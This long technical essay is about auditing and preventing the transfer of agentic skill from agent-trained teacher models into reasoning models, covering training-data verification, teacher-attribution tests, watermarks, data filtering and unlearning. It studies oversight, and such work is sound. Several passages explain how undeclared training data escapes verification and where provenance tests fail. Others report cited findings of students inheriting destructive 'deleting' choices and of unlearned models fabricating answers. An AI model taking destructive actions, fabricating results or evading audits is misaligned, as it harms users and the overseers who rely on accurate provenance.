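Machine-readable records would help most when somebody corrects one. If Model B's developer later discovered that the model's training data had included agent runs, a program could find every dataset B generated and every model trained on those datasets. If the records were prose documents, Model A's developer might never learn of the correction.

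### Proving what a model trained on

All of these records depend on the developer telling the truth. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set out to replace that trust with a check. Under their scheme, a developer must convince an outside verifier that a particular dataset, and no other, produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would settle most doubts but take too much compute, so they look for tests that need less.

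One part of the scheme stops a developer from inventing a clean dataset afterwards. The developer must derive the random seed for the run from the data itself:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r ).

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, r is a random number that the developer picks, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of one document changes the seed and produces an unrelated order. A developer who swapped the agent-written traces for harmless text would therefore have to claim an order that doesn't match the checkpoints.

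To test for a match, the verifier uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. For a document d and weights W,

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where a lower loss means better prediction. In experiments on small language models, memorisation of each batch of text was highest at the checkpoint saved right after it. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the cost of training. When something looks wrong, the verifier retrains that part of the run and compares the weights.

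Verification is weakest against extra data that the developer never declares, which is what worries a reader of A's records. The verifier can't test whether the model memorised text that the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of undeclared code to one stretch of a run, the memorisation test missed it, but the weights had moved unusually far and retraining exposed the difference. The researchers say that a modest addition confined to a few stretches would escape detection. If A mixed its 2.5 billion tokens of traces evenly into 8 trillion, the traces would make up 0.03% of each stretch, far below anything the experiment tested.

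The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the seed requires all the data in advance and a model in reinforcement learning generates its data during training. The method therefore can't cover part of the training of almost every reasoning model, including R1-Zero. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* dates from before such models were common, and a year later *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed this limit. The 2024 paper also called for research on verifying that a model did not train on a given dataset, which is the kind of proof needed for a rule that excludes data.

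Even a perfect proof would link A's weights only to a file, without establishing who wrote it. If the teacher has open weights, an auditor could partly fill that gap. Given the exact version, prompts and sampling settings, the auditor would run the named model on a few hundred of the problems and check whether it gives the recorded solutions about the probabilities expected for its own output. The teacher's maker wouldn't need to cooperate, but the check identifies only the model that wrote the solutions. The auditor would still have to rely on the maker's statement about whether that model had agent training or learned from a model that did.

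## Testing for a teacher that was not declared

An auditor looking for a teacher that the developer hid has to work from the finished model, or from the training text if the developer hands it over. Researchers have built tests for both. The best tests can very reliably identify the teacher from a list of candidates, but they are much worse at detecting whether there was a hidden teacher at all.

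### Who wrote this text?

Language models have habits of wording that people rarely notice but a classifier can learn. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models of 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On new answers it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal lies in word choice, since classifiers trained on answers with the words in random order still scored 88.9%. Classifiers trained on another model's paraphrases of the answers scored 91.4%.

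This method requires the suspect text and many samples from each suspected model. Its main weakness is that the classifier has to choose a model from the list of suspects. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. If the real teacher is missing from the list, an auditor could repeatedly identify the wrong model as the teacher.

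Closely related models are also hard to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This matters for the exclusion because one release of a model may have had no agent training and the next a lot. Sun and colleagues could tell a base model from its chat-tuned version 96.8% of the time, so a whole stage of training can leave detectable habits. They didn't test two copies that differ only in agent training, which is the pair an auditor would most like to tell apart.

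### One alarm in four

Even with an accurate classifier, most flags are false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose A downloads a public collection of 500,000 reasoning traces, 1% of which come from a banned teacher. The auditor's classifier correctly labels 97% of that teacher's traces and 97% of the rest.

| | Banned teacher's traces | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the collection | 5,000 | 495,000 |
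| Flagged by the classifier | 4,850 | 14,850 |

Only 4,850 of the 19,700 alarms are correct, or 24.6%. In general, if p is the true share of banned text, s the share of it that the classifier catches and e the share of other text that it flags by mistake,

share of alarms that are correct = p × s / ( p × s + (1 − p) × e ).

A developer that only wants clean data can accept this, because deleting every flagged trace would remove 4% of the collection. But an auditor can't accuse a supplier based on one flagged document. The example also assumes favorable conditions for the classifier, since Sun and colleagues measured the 97.1% figure on text from five equally common models, not on text from any source.

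Testing the whole collection at once gives a much better answer. If none of the traces came from the banned teacher, the auditor would expect 15,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 120. The actual count of 19,700 is far above that. A random sample of 10,000 traces would be enough, because it would produce about 394 alarms instead of the expected 300, with a standard deviation of 17.

The auditor has to know the false-alarm rate precisely, though. If it were 4% for this kind of text instead of 3%, a clean collection would produce 20,000 alarms, more than the contaminated one does in the example, and testing more documents wouldn't help. The auditor should therefore measure the rate on traces of known origin from similar problems.

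The test is much easier if one teacher wrote everything, as with the traces that A collected itself. Of 100 traces, the classifier would flag about 97 if the banned teacher wrote them and about 3 if it didn't, so a small error in the false-alarm rate makes no difference. But the result can still be wrong if the classifier wasn't trained on the actual teacher's output. For example, a classifier trained without Grok's output would attribute most of a dataset written by Grok to ChatGPT, however many documents it checked.

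### Tracing a teacher from its student

An auditor without the training data can still look for signs of the teacher in the student's answers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier distinguished the two students' answers with 98.9% accuracy.

Identifying a student's teacher is harder than telling two students apart. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger models. Comparing the wording of student and teacher gave almost no useful signal, and neither did checking which teacher assigned the student's text the highest probability. They got better results from grammar, by training a simple classifier to identify each teacher from common sequences of four parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun. On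 the students' text, the classifier picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. The method needs only text, but an auditor would want higher accuracy before accusing anyone.

More recent work gets better odds by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and compute

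score of a teacher = reference's loss on its answers − student's loss on its answers,

where the reference is the earlier version. In an invented example, the student's loss is 0.80 on teacher X's answers and 0.60 on teacher Y's. With its lower loss, Y looks like the better match. But the reference had a loss of 1.10 on X's answers and 0.65 on Y's, so Y's text was easy to predict all along. The score is 0.30 for X and 0.05 for Y, which points to X.

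Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students on about 1,000 solutions each and kept the 19 that had improved at maths. Their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. They also tested seven public models that other people had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the method picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven. The test questions don't have to match the training questions. In one experiment, the right teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 examples.

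This method requires more access than a text classifier does. The auditor needs the teachers' full reasoning and the probabilities that the student and the reference give to each token. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method never identified R1. It is therefore best suited to open-weight teachers like A's and least reliable for closed teachers that hide their reasoning.

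All these results assume that the teacher is on the list. To decide whether a listed teacher was involved, Rawat and colleagues check whether the top candidate's lead over the next one exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using some of the students and tested it on others. With the teacher on the list, the test detected the teacher's involvement in 13 of 19 cases, including all 12 with a reasoning model as teacher. With the teacher removed from the list, it raised no false alarms. But when they set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, the test named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases. The lead depends heavily on the teacher, so an auditor can't safely reuse a threshold for a new teacher.

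A would also have to supply the reference model, ideally the checkpoint saved just before the suspected stage of training. This choice can decide the result. For a student built on a chat-tuned Llama model and taught by GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 100% with a chat-tuned reference and 0% with a base one. If A used one model to write its traces and another to clean them up, it is not known which of the two the method would identify, and Rawat and colleagues leave that question to later work.

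### Did DeepSeek-R1 have an undeclared teacher?

Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on R1, one of the few plausible agent-free teachers. When they used an older DeepSeek model as the reference, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. Like o1, R1 also used special characters outside the basic English set unusually often.

If o1 did teach R1, then R1 has an ancestor whose training OpenAI hasn't published, and A could no longer confidently treat R1 as agent-free. The evidence is weak, and Rawat and colleagues call it preliminary. The signal from special characters was more than ten times as strong in R1 as in students they had deliberately trained on o1's output, so the distant reference model may have inflated it. An earlier checkpoint of R1 would make a far better reference. R1 could also have picked up some of OpenAI's style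 from the OpenAI answers in its web crawl. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

### Borrowed weights

A says that it pretrained its model from scratch. An auditor can test this part of the lineage claim by asking the model short questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspected parent f and the tested model g the same T random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token:

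μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / T.

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the auditor measures how often g agrees with several control models that can't be its parents. The auditor reports descent only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control. Suppose A's model agrees with a Qwen model on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,200 (invented numbers). The difference is nearly 8 standard errors, so the auditor would report that A's model descends from the Qwen model.

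The test works through an ordinary public interface. Using 3,000 prompts per model on two collections totaling over 600 models, it found 80% to 90% of the fine-tuned descendants, and 90% to 95% of its alarms were correct. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, so results for today's much larger models could differ. Descendants were also common in one collection, making up 383 of its 531 models. If few developers lied about their base model, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

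The test needs well-chosen controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of alarms that were correct fell to 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in a collection that also contained specialised models. A medical model resembles any other medical model more than it resembles a general chatbot, which can cause a false alarm. Using more prompts also produced more false alarms, because the test then picked up weaker similarities unrelated to descent.

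*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for a list of possible parent models. It measures how far each candidate's output is from the tested model's, then shuffles these distances among the candidates for each prompt to see how large a lead the closest candidate could have by chance. If the real lead is no larger, the auditor concludes that no remaining candidate stands out. A classifier with a fixed list can't give this answer, although the result may also mean that the auditor used too few prompts.

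Tests of whether one model descends from another check for shared weights. A developer that pretrained its own model could pass such a test even if every reasoning trace it trained on came from an undeclared agent.

### Marks that a student learns

A teacher's maker can watermark its text to make it easier to trace. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens select a "green" part of the vocabulary, perhaps a quarter of it, and the teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than usual. Readers see ordinary text, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

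Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the watermark's green tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-1 on 100,000 questions and answers from Llama-2, varying the watermarked share from none to all. They then ran other watermarked text through the student and checked whether its predictions favoured green tokens.

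The test's result is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much green if the student had never trained on marked text. With access to the student's weights, the p-value was below 1 in 100,000 when 5% of the fine-tuning data carried the mark. With access only to the student's answers, reaching that level took about 10%. If the teacher's maker had kept a copy of what it sent to the student's developer, 1% was enough in either case. Repeated phrases can cause false positives, so the test has to correct for them. Without that correction, one test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a student that had seen no marked text.

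Newer fingerprints are designed for the student from the start. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in for the unknown student to predict which green tokens a student would learn from most. They change the teacher's preference for token t in proportion to

Δₜ = qₜ × (1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜ × L if it isn't,

where qₜ is the probability that the stand-in gives to t, and L is its total probability for green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a push of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.005. The older watermark pushes both equally and so spends much of its effect on words that the student would rarely use.

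On maths word problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both schemes, the new fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 in the student and the old one 0.09. That is a clear improvement, but an auditor who tested 1,000 honest developers at the 0.01 level could still accuse up to 10 of them. More test data helps a lot. Xu and colleagues use the bound

p = exp( −2n (g − γ)² ),

where n is the number of test contexts, g is the student's average probability of a green token and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If γ is 25% and the student reaches 27%, the p-value is 0.45 with 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 with 10,000.

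Marks have an advantage over the other tests because a maker could give each release its own key. An auditor could then tell an agent-trained release from an earlier one without agent training, however similar their style. But the maker must add the mark before anyone collects the text, only someone with the key can test for it, and later training can weaken the trace. The software that runs a model normally adds the mark as it picks each token, so an open-weight teacher run on A's own machines would produce marked text only if its maker had trained the mark into the weights. Finding no mark in A's model would therefore be very weak evidence that it had no undeclared teacher.

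### What a match doesn't tell the auditor

Detecting an agent-trained teacher doesn't show that the student gained any agentic skill. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 maths solutions, and nobody would expect so few to turn a student into an agent. The tests detect style, which passes easily from teacher to student, and none of these studies measured whether agentic skill passes with it.

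The tests also miss some teachers. A's second open-weight model graded answers but wrote nothing, so a classifier has no text to examine and the student has no mark to learn. Rawat and colleagues tested only students that had learned by imitating a teacher's text. The method of Egan and colleagues looks for hidden traits in a student's weights and does not name a teacher. It always returns a direction, even if the student inherited nothing, so somebody still has to test how that direction affects the model's behaviour.

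### Testing what the student can do

An auditor who cares about agentic skill should therefore also test for it directly, using the same measures that define leakage. No published audit does quite this for a model whose developer claims to have left out agent training, but the earlier experiments suggest a workable procedure:

1. Choose a reference model. The best choice is A's own base model, trained to reason only on problems that a program can check, with no borrowed traces or grades.
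2. Fix the tasks, the harness, the limit on actions and the size of difference that counts, all before testing. Include some tasks that a model can solve only by acting and some where acting is optional.
3. Test both models as they are.
4. Fine-tune a copy of each on the same 100 recorded agent runs, and repeat with several random seeds.
5. Test the fine-tuned copies on the same tasks.

The fine-tuning is meant to bring out latent ability. It should use only a small set of runs, since a large one would teach both models enough to hide a head start. The runs should come from a model unrelated to any suspected teacher. Otherwise A's model might learn faster just because it had already learned the teacher's style.

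Here is an invented result, with 500 tasks per model:

| | A's model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 22% | 20% |
| After 100 agent runs | 41% | 27% |

The 2-point difference in the first row is within the margin of error. After fine-tuning, the difference is 14 points with a standard error of about 3, which is hard to attribute to the chance selection of tasks. Before calling this an inherited head start, the auditor should fine-tune both models on a small set of examples from an unrelated task, such as legal translation. If A's model learns that faster too, it may learn new tasks faster in general.

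This procedure needs access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning. The reference model is harder to get, because making it takes a second round of reasoning training. An auditor who can't get one could use a public model with similar maths scores and a well-documented history, but would then have trouble telling inherited skill apart from the effects of other differences between the two laboratories' models. Even an ideal reference model would share any skill that A's model gained from agent runs in the web crawl.

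### When lineage and behaviour disagree

If the lineage tests point to an undeclared agent-trained teacher but A's model does no better than the reference on agent tasks, the auditor should first check whether the real teacher is missing from the list of suspects. If the finding holds up, A's record is wrong and A has broken any rule that bars such teachers. That is serious because the rest of the record depends on the same people's honesty, but it doesn't mean that the model is an agent. With 500 tasks per model and scores near 30%, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of less than about 6 points, so the auditor should report that limit instead of saying that no agentic skill passed to the model.

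The opposite case, where the lineage tests find nothing but A's model learns to act much faster than the reference, is harder. A clean lineage test is only moderate evidence that there was no hidden teacher. If an auditor initially puts the chance of a hidden teacher at 10%, and the test catches 13 cases in 19 with no false alarms, a negative result lowers that chance to about 3%. If the suspected teacher hides its reasoning or only graded, a negative result should hardly lower the suspicion.

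The head start could also have an innocent cause, such as unusually good reasoning training. The auditor can narrow down the cause by retraining the model with one borrowed ingredient replaced at a time, starting with the grader because the lineage tests can't detect its influence. If the head start disappears when people or programs do the grading, the grader was probably the source. The retraining could take months, and anyone deciding in the meantime whether to give the model tools should rely on the behavioural result, since a capable agent needs the same precautions wherever its skill came from.

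## Filtering agentic content and cleaning a teacher before use

A developer that cannot trace where its data came from, or decides that no agent-free teacher is good enough, can still try to keep agentic skill out of the student. It can filter agentic text from the training data, suppress the teacher's agentic ability before using the teacher, or build the student on a base model unrelated to the teacher's.

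### What an agentic filter would look for

The clearest sign of agentic text is a loop in which somebody acts, reads the result and acts again. A classifier could also look for the fixed syntax of tool calls, for terminal logs, and for long task plans that change partway through.

None of these signs is unique to agents. Programmers paste terminal logs into forum posts, and the documentation of many web services contains text that looks like tool calls. The loop appears in lab notebooks, repair guides and detective stories, and in good mathematical writing when a solver tests a guess on a small case and then drops the guess.

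A topic such as virology is easier to filter than agentic skill because it has its own vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from pretraining data, using key terms that a language model had picked out of specialist documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. Agentic skill has no such list of terms. It lies in how one passage relates to an earlier one, for example when an edit on line 900 of a log responds to an error on line 40, so a classifier has to read both passages to detect it.

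The developer also has to decide whether to remove trial and error by humans as well as by models. Leakage includes only skill that comes from an agent-trained teacher, so a narrow filter would remove recorded model runs and keep human debugging threads. But a model's run and a programmer's terminal session can look almost the same. A broad filter would remove both, which might leave the model with less agentic skill than it would normally get from human text. It would also remove many examples of careful reasoning, which Developer A wants to keep.

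### Evidence from biology and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document that contained enough terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last phase of training. The classifier needed less than 1% of the training compute. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance when asked about biological threats, and their other abilities showed no clear decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of later fine-tuning on the material. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

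This resistance would protect an agentic filter much less. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training data, since the dataset they used and its companion tests cost over $200,000 to make. Good training data for coding agents is already public, including the runs used for Kimi-Dev.

The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained the relevant passage. A harness puts tool descriptions and results in the prompt, and a user can add sample runs. A filtered reasoning model might therefore pick up part of an agent's routine from its prompt.

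O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They cite models trained on data with toxic text removed, which sometimes resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. Agentic skill is between the two, since it is more specific than a tendency but spread over far more kinds of text than precise knowledge such as facts about viruses. Agentic propensity looks like a trait that filtering handles badly, so a developer would have to test for it separately.

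A finer filter may help with skills that are scattered through ordinary text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. The researchers then excluded these tokens from the loss, either leaving them readable or replacing them with a blank marker.

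At the largest model size, blanking out the tokens left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents only reduced it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in other subjects.

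Rathi and Radford use GPT-2 to explain why small fragments matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A model could learn agentic skill the same way, from a few exchanges in a long forum thread, but a document filter has to keep or discard the whole thread.

To apply token filtering to an agent run, a developer could blank out what the agent thought and did, and keep what the environment returned, such as source files and error messages. This reverses the usual loss for training on recorded runs. But the filtering would only work on passages that the classifier recognises. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, which is only a proxy for finding the tokens that improve medical ability. The proxy is probably weaker for agentic skill, because a sentence such as "That failed because the cache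 was stale, so clear it first" teaches something about recovering from errors without containing a tool call.

The filter also has its own lineage. Rathi and Radford labelled their classifier's training data with the help of Google's Gemma 2 and two of Anthropic's Claude models. If A built an agentic filter this way, its lineage graph would need an arrow labelled "filtered" from models that may have had agent training.

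### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a crawl of 8 trillion tokens contains 10 billion agentic ones. A filter catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 1% of everything else (all these figures are invented). In billions of tokens:

| | Agentic text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 10 | 7,990 |
| Removed | 9.5 | 79.9 |
| Left | 0.5 | 7,910.1 |

Only about 11% of the removed text is agentic. Most developers could accept losing 1% of a crawl, but the lost text would be mainly debugging threads and worked solutions, which are useful for training a reasoning model.

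The 500 million agentic tokens that remain look like a lot compared with the small demonstration sets. They are roughly 150 times the about 3.3 million tokens in the 78 runs in *LIMI*, and roughly 60 times the about 8 million tokens in the 100 runs that brought Kimi-Dev level with its original model's best score.

But agentic tokens affect a model differently in a crawl than in fine-tuning. In those experiments, the fine-tuning data was all agent runs, and the model trained on it last. In the filtered crawl, only about one token in 16,000 is agentic, and the rest of the training pulls the weights in other directions. Fine-tuning also changes what a model does by default, whereas pretraining mostly teaches it what tends to follow a given kind of text. A model could learn from 500 million scattered tokens how agent runs usually continue, and still answer an ordinary question without trying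 to act. A harness would then supply the kind of text that brings out what the model had learned.

Both models in those experiments had already received some agent training, which gave them a head start. The demonstrations were also complete runs in a consistent format. A filter misses the text that looks least like an agent run. That text could be less useful for learning to act, or it could include plain-language accounts of an agent's strategy.

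Dilution doesn't guarantee safety either. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on poisoned training data which found that the number of malicious samples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. This may not apply to agentic skill, because poisoning usually plants one narrow behaviour and acting well requires many. Still, Rathi and Radford also warn that large enough models might learn an ability from the few samples that filtering misses.

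A developer could test the filter by pretraining three identical models on crawls containing zero, 500 million and 10 billion agentic tokens, respectively, then counting how many recorded runs each model needs to reach a fixed score. If the first two models need about the same number, the filter is good enough for that crawl and model size.

### Giving the skill its own parameters

Shilov and colleagues developed a method that is less affected than filtering when labelling misses some text on the unwanted topic. In each layer, they reserve a few parameters for that topic, such as those of one attention head out of 32. Text labelled as on-topic can change only these reserved parameters, while unlabelled text trains the whole network. For some of the harmless text, they switch the reserved parameters off so that the model learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters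 to zero.

The method works because the reserved parameters already handle text similar to the unlabelled text on the topic, so that text tends to change them most. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, the missed tokens had the effect of 0.5% to 2% as many tokens seen in normal training. At those rates, 500 million missed agentic tokens would have the effect of 2.5 to 10 million.

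They also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. When a standard unlearning method was applied after training instead, restoring it took only 13 million. The reserved parameters slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the compute.

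This method is appealing for agentic skill because labelled agent runs could never change the ordinary parameters. Those parameters would still learn planning and checking from maths and human text, because solving problems requires both. Zeroing the reserved parameters should then leave roughly the skill a model has without an agent-trained teacher, which is what a developer worried about leakage wants. But agent runs share far more vocabulary with reasoning text than Spanish does with English, so unlabelled agent runs might change the ordinary parameters much more than unlabelled Spanish did. The experiments also measured only how well small models predicted text, not whether they could complete tasks.

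### Cleaning the teacher

A developer who wants a particular agent-trained teacher could try to make it forget how to act before using it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, unlearned an ability in one model and then distilled that model into another. Adapted to agentic skill, the procedure would be:

1. Collect recorded agent runs that the teacher should forget, and maths and science solutions that it should retain.
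2. Train the teacher to become worse at the runs and stay good at the solutions.
3. Test the cleaned teacher in a harness and on new maths problems.
4. Train a freshly initialised student on what the cleaned teacher produces.
5. Fine-tune the student on agent runs, and compare how fast it learns to act with a student of an agent-free teacher.

The simplest loss for step 2 is

loss = − (loss on agent runs) + (loss on solutions).

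Training lowers the total by making the runs harder to predict and the solutions easier to predict. Another method pushes the teacher towards giving every token the same probability on unwanted text. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove multiplication and division, the model still got 80% of additions and subtractions right, but only 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. A method that scrambles the model's internal activations did worse, leaving it with 62% of additions and subtractions right and 6.8% of multiplications and divisions, and its student relearned the unwanted operations more easily. The results for the student therefore depend on how well the developer cleans the teacher.

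The student's random initialisation in step 4 also matters. Lee and colleagues trained a copy of an original model to almost perfectly match the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted material, but the copy still relearned the material quickly. A randomly initialised student trained on the same outputs learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

### What it costs

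A's 2.5 billion tokens of reasoning traces are far too few to train a student from random weights. A could pretrain its own model, as it did, and use the cleaned teacher only to write the traces. This adds little cost, but it doesn't remove any agent runs from the web crawl.

Alternatively, the cleaned teacher could supply its probabilities for the whole pretraining corpus, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. If the corpus contained an agent run, the student would learn the cleaned teacher's poor predictions instead of the agent's real next step. A wouldn't have to find every run in the crawl, since Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01% of their pretraining data.

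To save compute, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the cleaned teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise.

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0, and with almost none of the teacher's weights as α approaches 1. Higher values of α made the ability harder to relearn but required more training. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much compute.

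Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher at each distillation step. By a common rule of thumb, running a model on some text takes about a third as much compute as training it on that text. If the teacher is the same size as the student, distillation then takes closer to 80% to 107% of the compute of retraining, and a larger teacher would push it well above that, so the main saving would be in labelling.

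In a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model, the procedure made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues think the score fell because they distilled on too little text, 0.015% as much as the original pretraining corpus.

### Could cleaning make no difference?

Lee and colleagues removed Korean, two arithmetic operations and knowledge related to weapons. Agentic skill overlaps much more than these do with the reasoning that A wants to keep. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on models that take images and text. Every method that changed the models' parameters weakened their reasoning, although none was meant to. A method designed for reasoning models did severe damage, and some outputs only repeated "wait".

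The opposite failure would be harder to notice. Step 2 trains the teacher to fail at agent runs but not to write maths differently, and the solutions in the retain set discourage any change. The cleaned teacher could therefore fail every agent test and still write the same solutions as before, including any habits of planning and recovery in them.

Researchers could check for this before training a student by computing the cleaned teacher's probabilities for solutions that the original teacher wrote. If these are close to the original teacher's probabilities, a student would learn much the same from either teacher. If they differ a lot and the cleaned teacher's answers are still correct, the cleaning may have done something useful. In that case, the missing experiment on reasoning traces could include the cleaned teacher as a third teacher.

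Research on unlearning in agents has so far concentrated on removing specific information or behaviour while leaving the agent able to act. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, remove chosen information from both an agent's weights and its stored memory. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) trains agents to stop looking up what they were supposed to forget, while still using tools normally for everything else. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) makes an agent forget particular sequences of actions but keep its ability to complete the task. The training in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* could perhaps be adapted to penalise all tool use, but a teacher that never calls a tool may still know how to plan a long task.

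A cleaned teacher might also make things up. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports experiments in which models that had unlearned a fact fabricated an answer instead of declining to give one. If a teacher that had unlearned tool use behaved similarly, it might invent the results of calculations, and A would have to filter those out of the traces.

Cleaning is easier to verify in a grader, because A can measure the unwanted preference directly. A could train the grader until it gives the same rating to answers with and without unrequested next steps, then test it on new answers.

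### Choosing an unrelated base model

A developer that fine-tunes an existing base model can choose one unrelated to the teacher model. This mainly protects against subliminal transfer of skills, which has so far worked only between models that share a base.

Choosing a different size from the same family is probably not enough. Dang and colleagues trained students in both directions between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the rate of destructive first choices rose by 13.0 and 14.8 percentage points. They ran no control teachers for these pairs, so the teacher's habit of deleting may explain only part of the rise. Until somebody runs those controls, a cautious developer would choose a model from another family.

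Rewording the data is a less reliable way to stop a teacher's traits from passing to its students. Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in their training sets, and the students still picked up the teacher's favourite animal in many cases. Freezing the students' early layers only partly reduced the transfer, and the students learned less maths as the researchers froze more layers.

Using an unrelated base doesn't stop the student from copying habits visible in the traces, or prevent a grader from rewarding initiative. The base may also bring agentic skill if its makers trained it on agent runs. On-policy distillation weakens the protection that an unrelated base gives, as it did for the preference for bears.

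### Which of these can replace records?

A developer can use a content filter in place of provenance records when the rule concerns only what a text contains and no usable records exist. This applies to agent runs in a web crawl, because nobody recorded how most web pages were produced. The developer's claim must then include the filter's miss rate, which the developer should measure by mixing known agent runs into the crawl. For reasoning traces, a filter can only supplement the records, because solutions that contain nothing recognisably agentic may still carry the teacher's habits.

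Cleaning is the only one of the three methods that could eventually replace the record of a teacher's history. If tests showed that a cleaned teacher's students learn to act no faster than an agent-free teacher's, it would matter much less how the original teacher acquired its skill. Those tests would require the same comparison of students that measures leakage, repeated for each new teacher. For now, cleaning is an extra precaution for developers who already know that their teacher is an agent.

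Choosing an unrelated base model doesn't remove the need for records, because the developer has to know where both sets of weights came from to tell whether they are related. If the records are missing, the developer can compare the two models' answers to short prompts, as Nikolić and colleagues did, but a negative result shows only that the test found no relationship. The student's base model may still have had agent training.
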